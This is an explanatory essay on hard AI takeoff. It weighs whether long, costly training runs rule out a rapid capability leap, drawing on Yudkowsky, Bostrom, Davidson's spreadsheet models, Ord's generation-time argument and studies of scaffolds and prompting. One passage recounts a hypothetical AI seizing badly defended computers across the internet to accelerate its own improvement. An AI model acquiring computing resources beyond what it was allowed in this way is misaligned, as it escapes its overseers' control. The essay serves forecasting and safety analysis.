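# Hard Takeoff and the Cost of Training Runs: Whether AI Could Leap Ahead Through Better Techniques Alone

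## What a hard takeoff is, and the argument that training costs rule it out

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A hard takeoff takes days to months, too fast for outsiders to respond while it happens. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on a forum that has hosted much of this debate, defines a soft takeoff as one that takes years or decades. Some writers call a hard takeoff "FOOM", after the imagined sound of something suddenly expanding.

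How long a takeoff lasts matters because developers mostly make AI safe by fixing problems after release. When users find a way round a model's safeguards, the developer fixes the vulnerability in the next version. The French AI safety centre CeSIA points out in its textbook chapter *Takeoff* that in a fast takeoff, developers might have to fix every vulnerability before release, because the system could soon be too powerful to modify safely.

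People often doubt that a hard takeoff could happen because today's AI systems require expensive training runs that last weeks or months. If every real improvement requires another such run, AI abilities cannot increase sharply within a week.

### What a training run is

*EngGPT2* (2026) reports the training cost of EngGPT2, a small language model. Like other language models, it consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The weights start out more or less random. During training, the program predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and after each batch an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions.

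Training EngGPT2 took about 250,000 GPU-hours in total, where a GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for one hour. At €2 an hour, that comes to €500,000. Pretraining, the long first stage on general text, used about 235,000 of those hours, which is 19 days of continuous running on 512 chips or five months on 64. The amount of calculation is the same either way. Researchers call it compute and measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. EngGPT2 needed 5.7 × 10²² of them.

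A rule of thumb connects that figure to the size of a model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the standard version, in which training compute is 6 × N × T, where N is the number of weights active for each token and T is the number of tokens processed. Training a model with 3 billion active weights on 3 trillion tokens of text would take 5.4 × 10²² FLOP, close to the compute used for EngGPT2's pretraining. Running the finished model, called inference, skips the correction step and takes about 2 × N FLOP per token. A thousand-token answer from this model takes 6 × 10¹² FLOP, so nine billion answers would use as much compute as the training did.

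Developers can also change a model after the main run by fine-tuning it, which means training it briefly on selected material, such as examples of good answers. For EngGPT2, the final stages of this kind took about 4,000 GPU-hours, well under one per cent of the compute, though they may account for a larger share of the model's usefulness. Developers can also add a scaffold, which is software around the model that plans, calls tools, stores notes and feeds results back in, without changing the weights. A programmer could write one for EngGPT2 in an afternoon, and it would take effect immediately.

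Training runs for leading models are much larger. The research group Forethought, in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimates that a leading training run takes about three months and that major releases come one to two years apart. In its toy model, the group assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 100 days and 10²⁹ FLOP, about 1.75 million times EngGPT2's total.

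### Speed, jumps and leads

People debating takeoff often conflate three separate questions: how long AI capabilities take to rise, whether they jump along the way, and whether one project gets far ahead of the rest. A jump, or discontinuity, is a sudden advance that would have taken many years on the earlier trend.

Suppose an index of capability on which 100 is human level and 1,000 is far beyond it. The two series below are invented.

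| Step | Series A (one step = one month) | Series B (one step = one year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 105 |
| 2 | 400 | 110 |
| 3 | 800 | 331 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 347 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 365 |

Series A doubles every month. If it was already doubling every month before it reached 100, its growth from 100 to 1,000 continues the existing trend. That growth takes less than three and a half months, so it is a hard takeoff without a discontinuity. Series B grows by 5 per cent a year, except in the third year, when a single release triples it. The release adds more than twenty years of ordinary growth at once, but the series still takes about 26 years to grow from 100 to 1,000.

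Forecasts can fall in between. Tom Davidson, a researcher who built a detailed model of takeoff in 2023, estimated that it would take roughly three years to go from AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, which is gradual, continuous and fast. *On Discontinuous and Fast Takeoff* (niplav, 2024) also classes the forecast as fast but not very discontinuous.

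Capability has no agreed unit, so the shape of any such curve depends on the scale used. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks linear in Elo ratings and exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The dates at which a program beats particular players are the same on both scales. This is a reason to argue about durations where possible and to be wary of the word "explosive".

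Whether one project gets far ahead depends on the speed of progress and on how close its rivals are. Two laboratories three months apart differ by a factor of eight on Series A, but by only about 1 per cent on Series B, outside the year of the jump. If they are a week apart on Series A, they differ by less than 20 per cent, so a takeoff can be hard without any laboratory being far ahead.

### Where the idea came from

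Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers (included in the timeline of early arguments in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine better than any person at all such activities could design still better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". "Unquestionably" was too strong, because Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion need not follow if new ideas get harder to find or if the process runs short of some other input. Good's sentence also leaves open how long the explosion would take.

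Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that a takeoff would be quick. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he expected an AI that rewrites its own thinking either to peter out rapidly or to go FOOM. Growth at a pace comfortable for humans would need a law of diminishing returns that was "exactly right", and he saw no reason to expect one. The essay also describes sudden gains that don't depend on self-improvement. An AI running on a thousand processors, with fifty years of work ahead of it to carry out its planned improvements, might take over badly defended computers across the internet or rent more. Yudkowsky guessed that 10,000 times the computing power might make such a system improve only ten times faster. That would cut the fifty years to five, and any further speedup would have to come from improvements compounding. Sudden gains could also come from fast chips that nobody yet knew how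 to use for thinking, or from the moment when an AI first understands AI theory as well as human researchers do.

Yudkowsky declined to quantify the path, and a reader replied that someone who can't predict quantitatively can't rule out six months either. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that the economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky publicly at length that year, thought AI would develop more like the Industrial Revolution, with inventions building on one another over decades.

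In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom's slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, the moderate one months or years, and the fast one minutes to days. A hard takeoff of days to months therefore covers Bostrom's fast category and the quick end of the moderate one. Bostrom also proposed that the rate of change in intelligence equals optimisation power (the effort going into improvement) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, because optimisation power would probably rise around human level while recalcitrance might well fall.

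That formula includes no waiting time, so doubling the effort immediately doubles the rate. But researchers who find a better design still have to wait for a training run to finish before they have a better model.

### The cost argument

A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay noticed the difficulty, suspecting that a working AI's code would be small and already well optimised, and that its "mind" would consist mostly of a vast number of learned coefficients. This describes EngGPT2 fairly well. An AI that improves by rewriting its program gets the benefit when the program restarts, but if its ability is in the weights, a new design needs newly trained weights.

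*Foom seems unlikely in the current LLM training paradigm*, a LessWrong post from the period of GPT-4, turns this into an objection. Even if GPT-4 could improve its own architecture, somebody would have to train the new version from scratch, which would take a long time and would be hard to hide. The post's target is the most extreme scenario, many generations of model in under 24 hours, and one participant in the discussion below it put the resulting limit at "maybe weeks instead of minutes". To rule out more than that, the argument needs three premises:

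1. A much better system needs a new training run.
2. Such runs take months and large sums of money, and nobody can shorten them quickly.
3. Each run brings a modest, foreseeable step in capability.

Therefore capability cannot leap within days or weeks.

Without premise 3, the argument shows only that better models arrive months apart. If a single three-month run could take AI from human level to far beyond it, the whole takeoff would happen within that run and would still be hard. Whether the argument rules out a takeoff of, say, six months depends on how many steps AI would need to get from human level to far beyond it, if each step is no larger than premise 3 allows.

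Refuting any one premise is enough to defeat the argument. That would not by itself establish a hard takeoff, since a way to avoid retraining might work once and then yield no further gains.

**Premise 1** fails if a trained system can become much better with little or no change to its weights. Forethought lists better prompting, better tool use, cheaper inference and perhaps fine-tuning as improvements that could take effect almost immediately. A commenter under the LessWrong post imagined a powerful predictive model held back by clumsy surrounding software, where fixing the software would make the system much more capable at once. Another suggested that future models might understand their own weights well enough to edit them directly, but someone replied that learning to do so would itself take many compute-intensive experiments. A human-level model that thinks tens or hundreds of times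 faster than a person might also get through decades of theory in a year without being redesigned. A scaffold that lets EngGPT2 look things up makes it more useful, but such additions undermine premise 1 only if their gains can match those from a new generation of models.

**Premise 2** combines a claim about money with a claim about time. EngGPT2's developers could price their training run by the hour. According to the LessWrong discussion *How concerned are you about a fast takeoff due to a leap*, a leading model's run can't be bought on a market, so a laboratory has to build the training system itself, which costs about ten times as much as the three or four months of use that one run requires. That makes it hard for a newcomer to compete. For a laboratory that already owns the system, a critic would have to show that the same machines could train the next, much better model.

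To rebut the argument about time, a critic would have to show that training runs can quickly become shorter. Forethought describes one way this could happen. A laboratory that doubles its training efficiency can train an equally capable model in half the time, if the work still divides well enough among the chips. EngGPT2's 19-day run would then take nine or ten days. AI that does AI research might find such efficiency gains much sooner than people would.

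**Premise 3** is a forecast about the size of steps, so a critic has to show how a big one could happen. Steps can be measured by algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. By their figures, better methods cut the compute needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A method that saved another factor of 700 in one step would bring seven years of such progress at once, and a laboratory could use it on chips it already had. Capability may also have a threshold, where an ordinary increase in training produces an extraordinary result. Yudkowsky pointed to humans and chimpanzees, whose abilities differ greatly although their brains are similar in gross anatomy. He called this only a light suggestion, because the two lines separated long enough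 ago for many small changes to add up. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects that weaker versions of any such advance would come first and would already be making a visible difference.

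## How far the time and cost of training limit the speed of progress

Premise 2 of the cost argument is that training runs take months and large sums of money, and that nobody can shorten them quickly. Money limits progress less than time does, because a laboratory that already has the chips can afford another run but still has to wait for the result.

### The price of a run

A training run that keeps 100,000 top-end chips busy for 90 days uses 216 million chip-hours. It would cost roughly $320 million to $650 million at the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Their estimate, made for the research institute Epoch AI, is that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final runs for all its released models, including GPT-4.5. A final run produces the version a company releases. The estimate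 excludes the trial runs that developers use to prepare for it.

OpenAI's budget has since grown far beyond that. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. At that rate, OpenAI would spend $500 million in less than four days. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX alone costs $1.25 billion a month, according to SpaceX's prospectus as cited in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Dina (2026), in *We must pay Google the difference*, reported that Anthropic had $518 billion of compute commitments that it largely could not cancel. A month later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the commitments at roughly $800 billion based on the full filing.

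If a company has to pay for its chips whether or not it trains on them, a training run only takes them away from other work, such as running experiments or serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 equalled about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the 100,000-chip run would have used about 6 per cent of it. The price of training does little to slow the leading companies, though it does keep newcomers out.

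Final runs also take up a small part of the research budget. Denain and Wu estimate that they accounted for 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and for 12.3 and 22.6 per cent at two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The final runs' share of the computation is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. At 9.6 per cent, a year of final runs would occupy all the research chips for 35 days. A laboratory could therefore shorten a run by moving chips to it from other research, as long as the work divides among that many chips. But it would have to interrupt the experiments it uses to decide what to train next, and those take most of the compute.

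A better model doesn't always require a larger training run. Before GPT-5, OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT generation, but Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5.

### Why runs should stop getting longer

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, says that training runs can take three months or more. It calls training probably the most important of the slow processes that could hold back AI research. Epoch AI examined 38 leading language models released after 2020 and found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year. Longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

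In 2025 Epoch AI expected training runs to stop getting longer by around 2027. The reasoning comes from *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022). A laboratory that wants the best possible model by a fixed date can start early and train for longer, or start later with better chips and algorithms. In the simplest version of the argument, the laboratory commits to its chips and algorithms on the day the run starts.

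If the value of a day's training on a fixed budget grows at a continuous rate g, a run of length L that ends on the deadline achieves training proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is largest when L = 1/g. According to Epoch AI's 2025 figures, algorithmic efficiency triples each year and hardware improves 1.35-fold for the same money. Together these give about a fourfold gain a year, so g is about 1.4 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

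If a laboratory has a deadline 18 months away and starts training at once, it gets 18 months of training at today's quality. If it waits 9.4 months and trains for the remaining 8.6, each month of training is worth three of today's, so it gets the equivalent of about 26 months. If it waits 15 months and trains for three, it gets the equivalent of only 17. A laboratory that trains for much longer than the optimum will lose to a rival that started later.

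The best length for a training run depends heavily on which kinds of progress g includes. With the figures available in 2022, Sevilla and colleagues found that it was 3.6 years if only hardware improves, 1.2 years if algorithms improve too, and 6.5 months if budgets also keep rising. Epoch AI later left rising budgets out of its calculation because a laboratory can add newly bought chips in the middle of a run.

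Epoch AI's central estimate was that the trend towards longer runs would reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, with a 90 per cent range from August 2025 to September 2029. At a growth rate of 1.4-fold a year, that trend would have stood at between four and five months in mid-2025, so three months may be a little short for the largest runs.

None of this sets a minimum length for a run. The best length is 1/g, so it shrinks when progress speeds up. If AI researchers made algorithms twice as efficient every month, the formula would give a best length of about six weeks. Runs of several months make sense at the present pace, but a laboratory in the middle of a takeoff would have good reason to shorten them.

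### Five doublings become six

A Forethought research note by Tom Davidson examines how far retraining limits the speed of AI progress. Davidson starts with a world in which better software takes effect at once and AI does all the research. Progress accelerates because better AI finds improvements faster. How quickly it accelerates depends on how many times software must double in quality before the rate of progress doubles. Davidson's rough answer is five, with a range from two to more than ten, based on estimates of how quickly research ideas get harder to find.

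The note then adds retraining as a second stage. Suppose a laboratory spends twelve months improving its software and three months training the next model, a cycle of fifteen months. After five doublings of software, AI does the research twice as fast, so the software stage takes six months. If training still takes three months, the full cycle takes nine, which is more than half the original fifteen.

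The laboratory can close the gap by using a sixth doubling in software efficiency to halve the length of the training run rather than to train a smarter model. Training then takes a month and a half, and the whole cycle takes seven and a half months. The pace of progress has now doubled, but this took six software doublings instead of the five that would have been enough without retraining.

On these numbers, retraining makes the acceleration only about 20 per cent slower and does not stop it. The slowdown is much larger in the extreme scenarios that the cost argument was meant to rule out, where progress would otherwise have accelerated very fast. If a single doubling of software would have doubled the pace of progress without retraining, it takes two doublings with retraining.

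The calculation assumes that one stage finishes before the other starts. Laboratories keep improving their software during a run, so the true penalty should be smaller.

### The toy model

Davidson also built a simple spreadsheet model, and its results make the cost argument much harder to dismiss. The model starts on the day a laboratory completes a 100-day training run that produces the first AI able to do all AI research. The laboratory then uses the compute from that run to make further improvements.

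In the version without retraining, all of this compute goes into finding better algorithms, which take effect at once. In the version with retraining, half goes into research and the other half into training the AI further. Better algorithms make each new day of training worth more. After 60 days a unit of compute adds four times as much effective training as it did on the first day. The AI itself has barely changed by then, because 60 days at half strength add little to the 100 days it has already had. The model's table puts its total effective training at 1.6 times the starting level after 60 days, 2.5 times after 100 and 13 times after 200. (The note's text gives higher figures for the last two, more than 3 and 100, so the exact path deserves little weight.)

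Davidson's measure of speed is the time until the model's curve goes vertical. Real progress would run into some limit before then, so this date marks the end of the explosive phase and is not a prediction of infinite ability. The main comparison is about 5 months without retraining and about 16 with it. Forethought also gives results for other assumptions and for a shorter first run:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | Months with retraining, 100-day first run | Months with retraining, 30-day first run |
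|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

The 5 and 16 months come from the row with three doublings, but Davidson's own best guess was about five doublings. In the row closest to that guess, the need to retrain lengthens the takeoff in this model from 8 months to 27. The takeoff stays within a few months only in the bottom row, where the pace of progress doubles after just one and a half doublings of software.

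### Why the two answers differ

Retraining adds 20 per cent to the time progress takes in the simpler calculation, but triples it in the spreadsheet. The results differ because the two methods assume different training times at the start. The spreadsheet starts when AI software is already improving about ten times faster than it does today, yet a run still takes 100 days. The simpler calculation assumes that laboratories have been shortening their runs as progress sped up, so a run would be much shorter by that stage. Cutting the spreadsheet's first run to 30 days brings the two results closer together, with retraining roughly doubling the time.

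Retraining would therefore slow a takeoff most if full automation of AI research surprised laboratories whose training runs still lasted months. If automation arrives gradually, laboratories have time and a reason to shorten their runs first. At one software doubling a month, the formula for the best run length gives six weeks, which falls between the 30 and 100 days that Davidson tried.

Both methods assume that a laboratory can always turn efficiency into speed. Training updates the weights many times in sequence, and each update must wait for the one before. A run of a million updates at five seconds each takes 58 days. More chips can shorten each update until they spend most of their time exchanging results. A new algorithm that achieves the same result with half as many updates halves the length of the run. But if it only reduces the calculation in each update, and exchanging results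 already takes up most of the time, the run may hardly get shorter. Davidson acknowledges that retraining could slow progress much more if training cannot be divided well enough among chips.

Breakdowns take time as well. Sevilla and colleagues cite Meta's logbook for its language model OPT, where engineers reported that they could not keep a cluster of 128 machines training for more than a day or two at a time. People had to find and fix each failure, but AI could presumably take over much of that work.

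The spreadsheet also assumes that the AI improves every day during training, which favors faster progress. A laboratory that trains each new model from scratch gets no improvement until the run ends. Ege Erdil, another researcher, built a version of the spreadsheet model with this stricter assumption.

The largest omission works in the opposite direction. The spreadsheet with retraining leaves out gains from making a trained model cheaper to run or from improving it after the main run, and Forethought notes that large gains of this kind could allow a very fast takeoff with no new run. Chan and colleagues suggest two ways around the problem of slow training: improving one model repeatedly after its main run, and making training more efficient. As of September 2026, they knew of no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training would hold back progress, or on how much either workaround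 could help.

### What a minimum waiting time rules out

In many models of an intelligence explosion, including Davidson's, the curve has a vertical asymptote, meaning that it passes every level before a fixed date. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, examined what it would take to produce such an asymptote in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The answer depends on generation time, which is how long it takes an AI to improve its successor, from the start of the research until the successor is at work.

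Most earlier models have no generation time, because they let ability improve continuously. If A stands for ability and its rate of growth equals A², then going from 1 to 2 takes half a unit of time, from 2 to 4 a quarter and from 4 to 8 an eighth. All the doublings together take one unit, so ability becomes infinite at that point. If the rate of growth equals A, every doubling takes equally long and growth is exponential. Ord points out a narrow range between these two cases. When the rate of growth is A × log A, ability grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite in a finite time. It squares itself at regular intervals, going from 10 to 100 to 10,000 to 100 million.

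If each round takes a fixed amount of time, only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the curve cannot go vertical, however large those amounts become.

The table below compares two invented cases, both starting from an ability of 1. In the first case, every round takes 90 days. The first round doubles ability, the second multiplies it by four, the third by eight, and so on. In the second case, each round adds only 0.1 but takes half as long as the one before.

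| Round | Fixed rounds: day it ends | Ability | Shrinking rounds: day it ends | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 2 | 90 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 180 | 8 | 135 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 270 | 64 | 157.5 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 360 | 1,024 | 168.8 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 450 | 32,768 | 174.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 900 | 36 million billion | 179.8 | 2.0 |

The shrinking rounds produce the asymptote because their lengths add up to 180 days. Infinitely many rounds would finish in that time, so even steps of 0.1 would carry ability past every level. The fixed rounds never produce an asymptote, although their steps are vastly bigger. The time ability takes to double still falls towards zero in the fixed case, from 90 days in the first round to 45 in the second and 30 in the third, so a shrinking doubling time is no sign that an asymptote is coming.

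Rounds must also shrink fast enough. If the second round takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter as long, and so on, their total length grows without limit. With a first round of 90 days, about 32 rounds would finish in the first year and about 1,870 in the first two years, which is still a finite number. By Ord's theorem, ability grows without limit in a finite time if and only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time and the gains add up to more than any limit.

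No real process could follow the schedule in the right half of the table. The 24th round would last less than a second, and ability would have only slightly more than tripled by then. The 90th round, which would bring ability to ten times its starting level, would have to finish in less time than light takes to cross an atom. Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero, because each way of improving AI probably takes some minimum amount of time.

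This conclusion depends less on the choice of scale than most claims about the shape of AI progress. Whether a curve looks exponential depends on the scale, but if a quantity goes to infinity at some date, its logarithm does too, at the same date. Some other changes of scale do matter. For example, when a system stops making mistakes, the average time between them goes to infinity, but its reliability as a percentage only reaches 100.

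The result gives the cost argument little support, though, because it only rules out infinite ability by a certain date, which hardly anyone expected. The fixed rounds in the table multiply ability a thousandfold within a year, and each could be an ordinary 90-day training run. On the invented index from earlier, where 100 is human level and 1,000 is far beyond it, two such runs could produce a six-month takeoff if each multiplied ability by 3.2. With three 90-day runs, each would need to multiply ability by about 2.2.

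Progress can still be fast even if there is a minimum generation time. If each round doubled ability and the minimum were ten days, ability would grow exponentially once rounds reached that minimum, doubling 36 times a year until some other limit stopped it. Ord describes a similar path, in which growth accelerates while automation shortens generations, continues for a while as a much faster exponential, and levels off as ability approaches a ceiling. Even if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, it would produce a decade of progress every year.

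Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the reinforcement learning that follows it. Pretraining takes months, while designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. A better scaffold can take effect within seconds, but Ord expects that an AI that kept redesigning its scaffold without changing its weights would soon run out of improvements.

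## What prompting, tools and scaffolding add to a model already trained

Premise 1 of the cost argument is that a much better system needs a new training run. This premise fails if changes to a finished model can improve it about as much as a new generation would. Researchers call such changes post-training enhancements, and they include better prompts, tools, scaffolds and brief fine-tuning.

### Measuring gains in training compute

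Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten extra points on a test of general knowledge may represent very different amounts of progress. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares such gains by converting them into training compute. Its measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement from a technique. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores 50 per cent on a test without the technique and 60 per cent with it. If a model without the technique would need compute C′ to score 60 per cent, the gain is C′/C.

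One of their calculations concerns a verifier, a model that picks the most promising of many attempted solutions to a mathematics problem. An ordinary verifier learns from whether the final answer in each training example is right. When people marked every step of the reasoning and the verifier learned from those marks, the share of problems solved rose by 8 percentage points. With the ordinary verifier, a model trained with about 200 times as much compute had scored 72 per cent instead of 52, a gain of 20 points. If each additional point requires the same proportional increase in compute, marking the steps was worth about an eightfold increase in training compute (200^(8/20) ≈ 8).

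Two measurements aren't enough to tell whether each point requires the same proportional increase in compute. If the first tenfold increase had produced 15 of the 20 points, the 8 points would have been equivalent to only a 3.4-fold increase. The same straight-line method can also give absurdly large estimates, such as a 1,200,000-fold gain on one hard mathematics test for a model fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific papers, with the most common of its answers taken as final. Davidson and colleagues call some of their estimates of this kind implausibly high.

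They mostly rely on lower bounds instead. If a small model with the technique beats a large model without it, the gain is at least the ratio of their training compute. This avoids the straight line, but it still overstates the gain if the large model had too little training for its size, as Google's PaLM-540B did.

The gain also depends heavily on the task. A model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools gained a factor of more than 20 on arithmetic and factual questions, but nothing on translation, even though one of its tools was a translation system. A high figure can also mean only that extra training does little for that test. And if no model can do a task unaided, such as operating laboratory equipment, the measure can't be applied. This makes scaffolds especially hard to assess, because they are often built to let a model do tasks it couldn't do before.

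### Five kinds of enhancement

The 2023 paper was the first systematic estimate of the gains from these techniques. It relied on published results rather than new experiments. Most of the techniques it surveyed improved performance on some benchmark more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. The paper sorted the techniques into five kinds.

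Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion weights, fine-tuned to call outside programs while it writes an answer. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates.

In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt includes a few examples of worked reasoning, and the model then reasons step by step before it answers. The model's weights stay the same, but it writes up to ten times as much text.

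Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) is a scaffold, a program that has a model propose several actions, tries them out, asks the model to reflect on what failed and explores further from the most promising results. On a programming test, it could try five options at each of eight levels, with two calls to the model for each option, making 80 calls instead of one. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting.

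A model can write 100 solutions to a problem and have a verifier pick one. A model with 6 billion weights that used this method did better than a model with 175 billion weights that had only learned from correct answers.

Developers can use a model to generate its own training data. The model writes programming puzzles and solutions, a computer runs the solutions, and the developers fine-tune the model on the ones that work. The improved model can then write more puzzles.

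| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Chain of thought | about 9 on several tests | none | up to 10 times |
| LATS | over 10 on programming | none | about 80 times |
| Verifier | over 26 on school mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Self-written puzzles | over 22 on programming | 0.04% | unchanged |

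No technique in the survey needed one-off compute above about 10 per cent of that used in the original training run, and many needed less than 0.1 per cent. That makes premise 1 false for particular tasks. A developer could get the benefit of twenty times more training, at least on arithmetic, by using an additional thousandth of the original run's compute.

The figures are probably somewhat too high, because the inventors of a technique choose which tests to report results on. Davidson and colleagues found a smaller gain from chain-of-thought prompting when they recalculated it with data from more recent models.

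### METR's experiment with agents

Broader tests show less dramatic gains. In March 2024 METR, a non-profit that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, published an experiment on agents, which are models in a scaffold that lets them take a series of actions. The experiment used 195 moderately difficult tasks, including repairing a broken server, building a simple web service and answering hard science questions using the web. Nobody had used the tasks to develop the agents. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, at least ten times what an efficient solution should have needed.

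METR tested GPT-4 after pretraining but before any fine-tuning, in a basic scaffold that let it run commands and Python programs. The model succeeded on 5 per cent of the tasks. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023, after fine-tuning it to follow instructions and use tools, succeeded on 30 per cent in the same scaffold. That improvement was about as large as the one from replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

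METR then tried to improve the agent further by rewriting the prompts and adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. Finally, it had the model propose eight actions at every step and used another model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to choose among them. Together, these changes raised the success rate from 30 to 38 per cent, which was not a statistically significant difference. Two popular scaffolds from outside METR did noticeably worse than METR's basic one.

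The large gain, from 5 to 30 per cent, came from the developer's own fine-tuning. It may be somewhat overstated, because METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. The later gain may be understated, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service and left out several obvious techniques. Even so, the order of the gains matters for takeoff, because a laboratory fine-tunes its model before release. Outsiders therefore see that gain as part of the new model, and much less remains for anybody to add afterwards.

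### How much the choice of scaffold matters now

Scaffolds became more important over the next year and then, on some tests, less so. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, compared the best available scaffold with a minimal one on SWE-bench, a test made of real software problems. The best scaffold's advantage peaked at almost 40 per cent in late 2024 and then began to shrink. AISI could not tell whether models had come to need less help or the test had become too easy.

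Published scores on the same benchmark also vary less between scaffolds when the model is stronger. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that GPT-4o solved between 23 and 39 per cent of the problems depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 solved between 73 and 78 per cent across three scaffolds. Upgrading the model inside a single scaffold added about 24 points.

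Most such comparisons run each combination of model and scaffold only once, although agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) therefore ran seven models in three scaffolds, which many researchers now call harnesses, and repeated the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run changed the result on a median of 13 per cent of tasks. Switching scaffolds also changed 13 per cent, and switching models changed 26 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37 of the 45 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line, and 36 or 37 in Claude Code, Anthropic's elaborate commercial scaffold.

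Further engineering on a mature scaffold seems to add little. Liu and Han also ran the older Opus 5 in a version of Claude Code from a year earlier, and the result was within one task of the current version's. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) followed 35 releases of another coding scaffold with the model held fixed. Token use nearly doubled, but the share of problems solved did not improve overall. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), neither commercial scaffold let its company's model complete significantly longer tasks than METR's own general-purpose scaffolds did.

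Some recent gaps between scaffolds are too big to dismiss as noise. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 solved 57 per cent of 63 hard command-line tasks in a scaffold called OpenHands and 30 per cent in one called PI. The difference is 17 tasks, about twice as many as would change in a repeat run at Liu and Han's rate. GPT-6 Astra did better in PI, solving 60 per cent there and 49 per cent in OpenHands. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites an even wider gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 68 per cent in a scaffold built for software work and 34 per cent in a general one.

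The run records suggest that much of the spread comes from scaffolds that fit a model badly and hold it back. PI sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 runs hung on a final command that never finished. OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating a failed action, which ended 55 runs, nearly all with Kimi K3. In the failures that Li and colleagues examined closely, the models began 180 of the 192 responses to an error without prompting from the scaffold.

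*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) fits the same reading. It tested a scaffold that shortens old tool output as the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) fills up. The scaffold raised the number of problems solved from 43 to 72 out of 169 when the window was very small, but results with and without it were close when the window was large.

### A benchmark that scaffolds transformed

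The most striking gains are on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple two-dimensional games with no instructions. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. The official test uses a bare scaffold without tools so that the model's weaknesses are easy to see.

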